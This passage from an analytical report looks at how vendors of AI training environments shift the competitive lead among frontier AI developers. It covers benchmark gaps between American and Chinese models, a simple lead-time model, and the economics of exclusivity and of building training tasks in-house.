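A developer could protect a model by offering it only inside its own products. Lambert does not expect any leading developer to give up its API soon, because too much of the business depends on it. Closing the API would not stop vendors, since their engineers could still write the leap-day tests in Claude Code.

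## Effects on the lead of the top developers

If vendors spread capability and know-how between developers, the leaders should stay ahead for less time. Nobody has measured that effect directly, but researchers have measured how far apart the developers' models are. The gap is very different for the leaders themselves, the Western developers behind them, and the Chinese developers.

### How far apart the developers are

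Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's score is the level of ability that best predicts all its results. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model can lose first place to its own developer's next release, so a company may lead for longer than any one of its models.

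In October 2026, the leading developers were almost level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google was the closest it had been to the top since February. In the latest version of a separate index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 62, according to 钛媒体.

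Meta and Amazon are huge companies, but their models trail the leaders'. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 50, so Anthropic had passed Meta's level at least about three months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of models whose trained parameters are public. He looked up the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American model of this kind, was 177 days behind. These figures don't cover start-ups such as Reflection AI or Thinking Machines Lab.

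The same method put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind, but other measurements of Chinese models vary widely. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 on two indices in July. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill.

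| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's set of benchmarks | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary estimate by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. In late October, Artificial Analysis added harder engineering and science tasks and more private tests to its index, and the same Kimi model fell from fourth place to twelfth, with a score of 47. The drop may be partly because developers can't train towards tests they haven't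 seen.

Each lag in the table is the time since American models reached the Chinese model's current level. scaling01 also estimated that Moonshot would take eight to nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

Chinese models' lag behind the frontier has probably shrunk over the longer run. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023, in data that run to about the end of 2025. Since January 2026, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Converting points into months is unreliable, though. Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. On cybersecurity, The Decoder reports a British government estimate that open models trail by four to seven months,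 down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

The commentary in 钛媒体 argues that the Americans widened their lead again in the second half of 2026. Raschka's figures don't show this for Moonshot, whose models were 95 days behind when it released Kimi K3 and 64 days behind when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### An illustrative model of the lead

A simple example with assumed numbers shows how vendors could affect such gaps. Suppose a leading developer trains its model to repair billing software, using tasks that a vendor made for it. If rivals can obtain comparable tasks six months later, when the leader's exclusivity ends, and then need three months to train on them, the leader is ahead in this skill for nine months.

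Now suppose that a share s of the leader's gains came from tasks the vendor sold to everyone at once. Rivals don't have to wait for those tasks, so the lead on that share is only T. The weighted lead is

L = (1 − s)(E + T) + sT = T + (1 − s)E

If s is 40%, this gives an average of 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6 months, since the rivals match 40% of the gains after three months and the rest after nine.

| Change to the assumptions | Weighted lead in months |
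|---|---|
| None | 6.6 |
| No shared tasks | 9.0 |
| 80% of gains from shared tasks | 4.2 |
| Exclusivity lasts 2 months | 4.2 |
| Exclusivity lasts 12 months | 10.2 |
| Training takes 1 month | 4.6 |
| Training takes 6 months | 9.6 |
| Rivals train on shared tasks at the same time as the leader | 5.4 |

The last row changes the model's assumption about when rivals start training. The other rows assume that they start only when the leader has finished, perhaps because they learn from the leader's new product which tasks are worth using. If rivals instead buy the shared tasks on the first day and train as fast as the leader, those tasks give the leader no lead.

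The vendor route can affect every term. Non-exclusive sales raise s. A vendor that has already learned to make good billing tasks can make comparable ones sooner, which reduces E. Tasks with fewer faults may also reduce T. If the vendor's experience cut E from six months to four, the weighted lead would fall from 6.6 months to 5.4.

Nobody appears to have measured s, which would require a developer to train models with and without its shared tasks. Contract lengths are private, and knowing them would not determine E, because another vendor may produce similar tasks before the contract ends. There is slightly more evidence about T. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro no more than 111 days after announcing Kimi K3, so three months of training is at least plausible, though a developer may start work on one model before releasing the previous one.

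The measured gaps can't supply the numbers missing from the lead-time model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, which is less than the three months included in the lead-time model for training alone. Moonshot may have trained on similar tasks before Fable 5.1 came out, or learned some of the same skills from public data or from Claude's answers. The lead-time model also covers only skills that rivals have to learn from tasks like the leader's, while a general index also covers other skills.

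### The case that environments level the field

A leading developer may spend months finding out which tasks improve its model, and a rival that buys similar tasks from the same vendor can skip part of that search. This could matter a lot, because training on tasks accounts for much of the recent progress. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from the later stages of training. They also note that Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, can train competitive models without the resources of a leading developer, because their users supply a stream of real work to learn from. Good tasks can apparently make up for some lack of resources, though these companies got theirs from their own products rather than from a vendor.

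Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to offer a more striking example in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building the part of a program that users see. Some observers credited Moonshot's investment in environments.

That explanation is plausible. Front-end work suits this kind of training because software can display each page the model builds and a model judge can score it. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, another skill that is easy to score. Answers to mathematics problems are also easy to check, but Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

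Kimi K3 was also weak at cyberattacks, where a program can often verify success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target for any of them, while the strongest models did so for about 20.

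Heavy spending by Moonshot on environments for a few chosen skills could explain this uneven profile, but there are other possible causes. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading, that developers train towards the skills public indices measure, and that Chinese developers have learned from American models' outputs. Even if environments did make the difference, Moonshot might have built them itself. Kourabi and Patel's belief that Moonshot bought from Surge was about an earlier model.

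### What a purchased task cannot supply

The buyer still has to pay for training. Mechanize estimates that the computing for one task costs about $2,400, more than the usual price of the task. A developer with $34 million could buy 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and train on them. If the vendor gave the tasks away, the same budget would cover about 14,200 tasks, 42% more. If the tasks still cost $1,000 but computing cost half as much, the budget would cover about 15,500. For tasks priced at $200, getting them free would increase the number the developer could train on by only 8%.

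Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected research computing for 2026 costs about 19 times as much, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two companies differ in size. ChinaTalk concludes that if rivals can copy models and steal expert data, access to computing becomes the more important long-term advantage. 钛媒体 points out that limits on chip exports also constrain training in RL environments, because an agent has to make so many attempts.

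This objection is weaker where tasks are expensive or hard to get. If a task costs $20,000, as a few do, getting tasks for free would let the developer train on about nine times as many. Public sources also cover some fields much better than others. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $1,000 each, those tasks would have cost almost $25 million. No comparable public archive exists for the working files of law firms. Vendors are therefore more likely to help a trailing developer catch up in law or accounting than in ordinary software repair.

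A weaker model may also fail to learn from tasks that are suitably hard for a stronger one, because it must succeed at least occasionally to learn. Even when it can learn, training costs more. If Claude solves a task once in 10 attempts and the weaker model once in 100, the weaker model needs ten times as many attempts for the same number of successes. Computing for that task could cost about $24,000 instead of $2,400. A trailing developer would do better with tasks that have become too easy for the leader's model, but it would have to wait while the leader trained on them.

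Vendors also have to work with released models, while the leading developers have stronger ones in-house. scaling01 notes that from 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, came out 105 days later. In the meantime, Anthropic could use a model of roughly that strength to write or check tasks, while an ordinary vendor could not. According to Interconnects, leading developers keep internal models for generating training data.

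This delay protects the leader mainly on tasks whose solutions only the unreleased model can find or check.

### Why the leaders may gain most from each other

The leading developers don't face most of these obstacles. They can afford the computing power, they buy from several of the same vendors, and their models have similar abilities. Legal tasks that Claude solves occasionally are therefore likely to be useful for training OpenAI's model too, but they may be nearly worthless to a developer whose model almost never solves them.

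Capability can also flow in both directions between two leading developers. If Claude is better at spreadsheets and OpenAI's model is better at debugging, a vendor can use each model to write and check tasks in its stronger field, then sell both sets to both companies. Anthropic's next model would then practise debugging on tasks that OpenAI's model helped to make, and OpenAI's next model would practise spreadsheet work on tasks that Claude helped to make. Will Brown's remark that vendors use Claude Code and Codex for tasks they sell to both companies is consistent with this. Both leaders would improve and become more alike, and a developer that gained nothing from the tasks would fall further behind them.

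The short leads on Epoch AI's index are consistent with this, but vendors may not have caused them. The leading developers were already close by about March 2024, when GPT-4 lost its lead. Most of the trade in environments came later, in the boom that followed OpenAI's first preview of o1 that September. Published research and staff moving between employers could have produced the same result.

Shared vendors also haven't made the leaders equally good at everything. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a programming test of 60 tasks on which agents have to choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognize when correct code shouldn't be shipped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and GPT-6 Astra 31.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Wonder. Small differences mean little with so few tasks, but the gap between Anthropic and Google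 is large. Kourabi and Patel thought in January that Google was using relatively little computing for reinforcement learning. If that was still true, Google could have had access to the same tasks as Anthropic and learned less from them.

### Buying exclusivity

A developer buying 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each would pay about $35 million more for exclusive rights. In the illustrative model, exclusivity gives the developer six more months as the only one with the skill, so it is worth buying if each of those months is worth more than about $5.8 million.

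The extra $35 million would be a small sum for Anthropic. Cloutier and colleagues put its annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month. Ignoring the cost of serving additional customers, the exclusive tasks would have to raise revenue by only about 0.1% over the six months to cover the extra cost. But if another vendor produced similar tasks after one month, the exclusive tasks would have to bring in the full amount in that month. The larger risk for the developer is therefore that exclusivity protects it for much less time than the contract term.

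It is unclear whether exclusive buying is growing, because nobody has published the share of sales that were exclusive in successive years.

### Building tasks in-house

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". OpenAI is hiring its own experts and runs a private platform called Feather for its contractors. xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it started. Developers also have the best experts in some subjects, above all AI research, and a vendor would struggle to hire equally good people to write tasks in those subjects.

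Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a developer that hired the same people directly could save at most about $333 on a $1,000 task. But it would need its own recruiters, engineers and reviewers. Hypothetically, if it employed 50 of them at $500,000 a year each, it would have to make about 75,000 tasks a year before the savings covered their pay. In-house work therefore probably suits the largest buyers, and a smaller one might do it only for secrecy.

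Google already owns many of the programs that others have to copy. Kourabi and Patel report that it has also tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to replicate.

In-house work hasn't replaced vendors so far. Mercor's revenue was still growing quickly in the first half of 2026, and a developer can expand its own team and its purchases at the same time. Wing VC's *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market—and Why* argues that if the whole process could run automatically, the leading developers would do it themselves. The venture capital firm expects much of the work to stay manual for some time. One reason is Foody's complaint about models that write criteria for their own mistakes.

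### Having the developer's own models write the tasks

When a model writes the tasks, the tokens cost very little, and a leading developer can use its own model without paying API prices. The main expenses are paying people to check the tasks and the compute needed to test whether they work. A developer that does all of this itself gives vendors nothing to resell and places no orders that they could use to guess its plans.

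This response is probably growing, though direct figures are lacking. In January, Kourabi and Patel saw promise in rubrics written by models but said developers still mainly bought data made by people. 钛媒体 cites a November study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was probably the main reason. The estimate covers all kinds of research, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from using AI to write tasks.

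When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger difference in capability. At 1.9 times the earlier speed, the 6.6-month lead in the illustrative model would represent as much improvement as 12.5 months did before. Even if the lead shrank by a few weeks, the difference in capability could still grow.

### Who pays for tasks that rivals can use

After the Mercor breach, ChinaTalk asked why a company would invest in high-quality datasets if hacks let others use them without paying. A vendor's sales to rivals create a milder version of this problem, since the rival pays the vendor but not the developer whose orders helped the vendor learn what to make. A developer could wait for a competitor to place the first orders, then buy the improved tasks itself.

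Waiting also has a disadvantage, because the developer that goes first has the skill to itself for some months. For a company with billions in monthly revenue, this may easily repay the price of the tasks. Selling the same environment to several developers can also increase total investment. If an environment costs $5 million to build and no single developer would pay more than $2 million for it, the vendor will build it only if it can sell to at least three, so a rule that made every sale exclusive would leave all of them without it.

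Anthropic seems to have accepted some of this sharing, since it advises new vendors and apparently wants many of them to compete. Kourabi and Patel point out that the vendors' investors then bear part of the cost. For ordinary tasks, Anthropic may gain more from low prices than it loses when its rivals pay those prices too.

The incentive problem is more serious for the experiments a developer runs to decide what to order, because the vendor can infer their results from the order. A developer might spend $5 million on computing to discover which tasks make its model better at accounting. Even if it bought those tasks under an exclusive contract, the vendor's staff could still suggest similar ones to the next client. If such discoveries spread quickly, developers have less reason to pay for them, or more reason to keep the resulting work in-house.

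A developer can also divide its orders so that no vendor sees the whole plan. Anthropic uses a dozen or more suppliers, which may have this effect whether or not it is intended. Wing VC expects the market to consolidate instead, with three to five significant vendors by 2030 that work almost as part of the developers' research teams. These vendors could probably make better tasks, but each would also know much more about its clients' discoveries.
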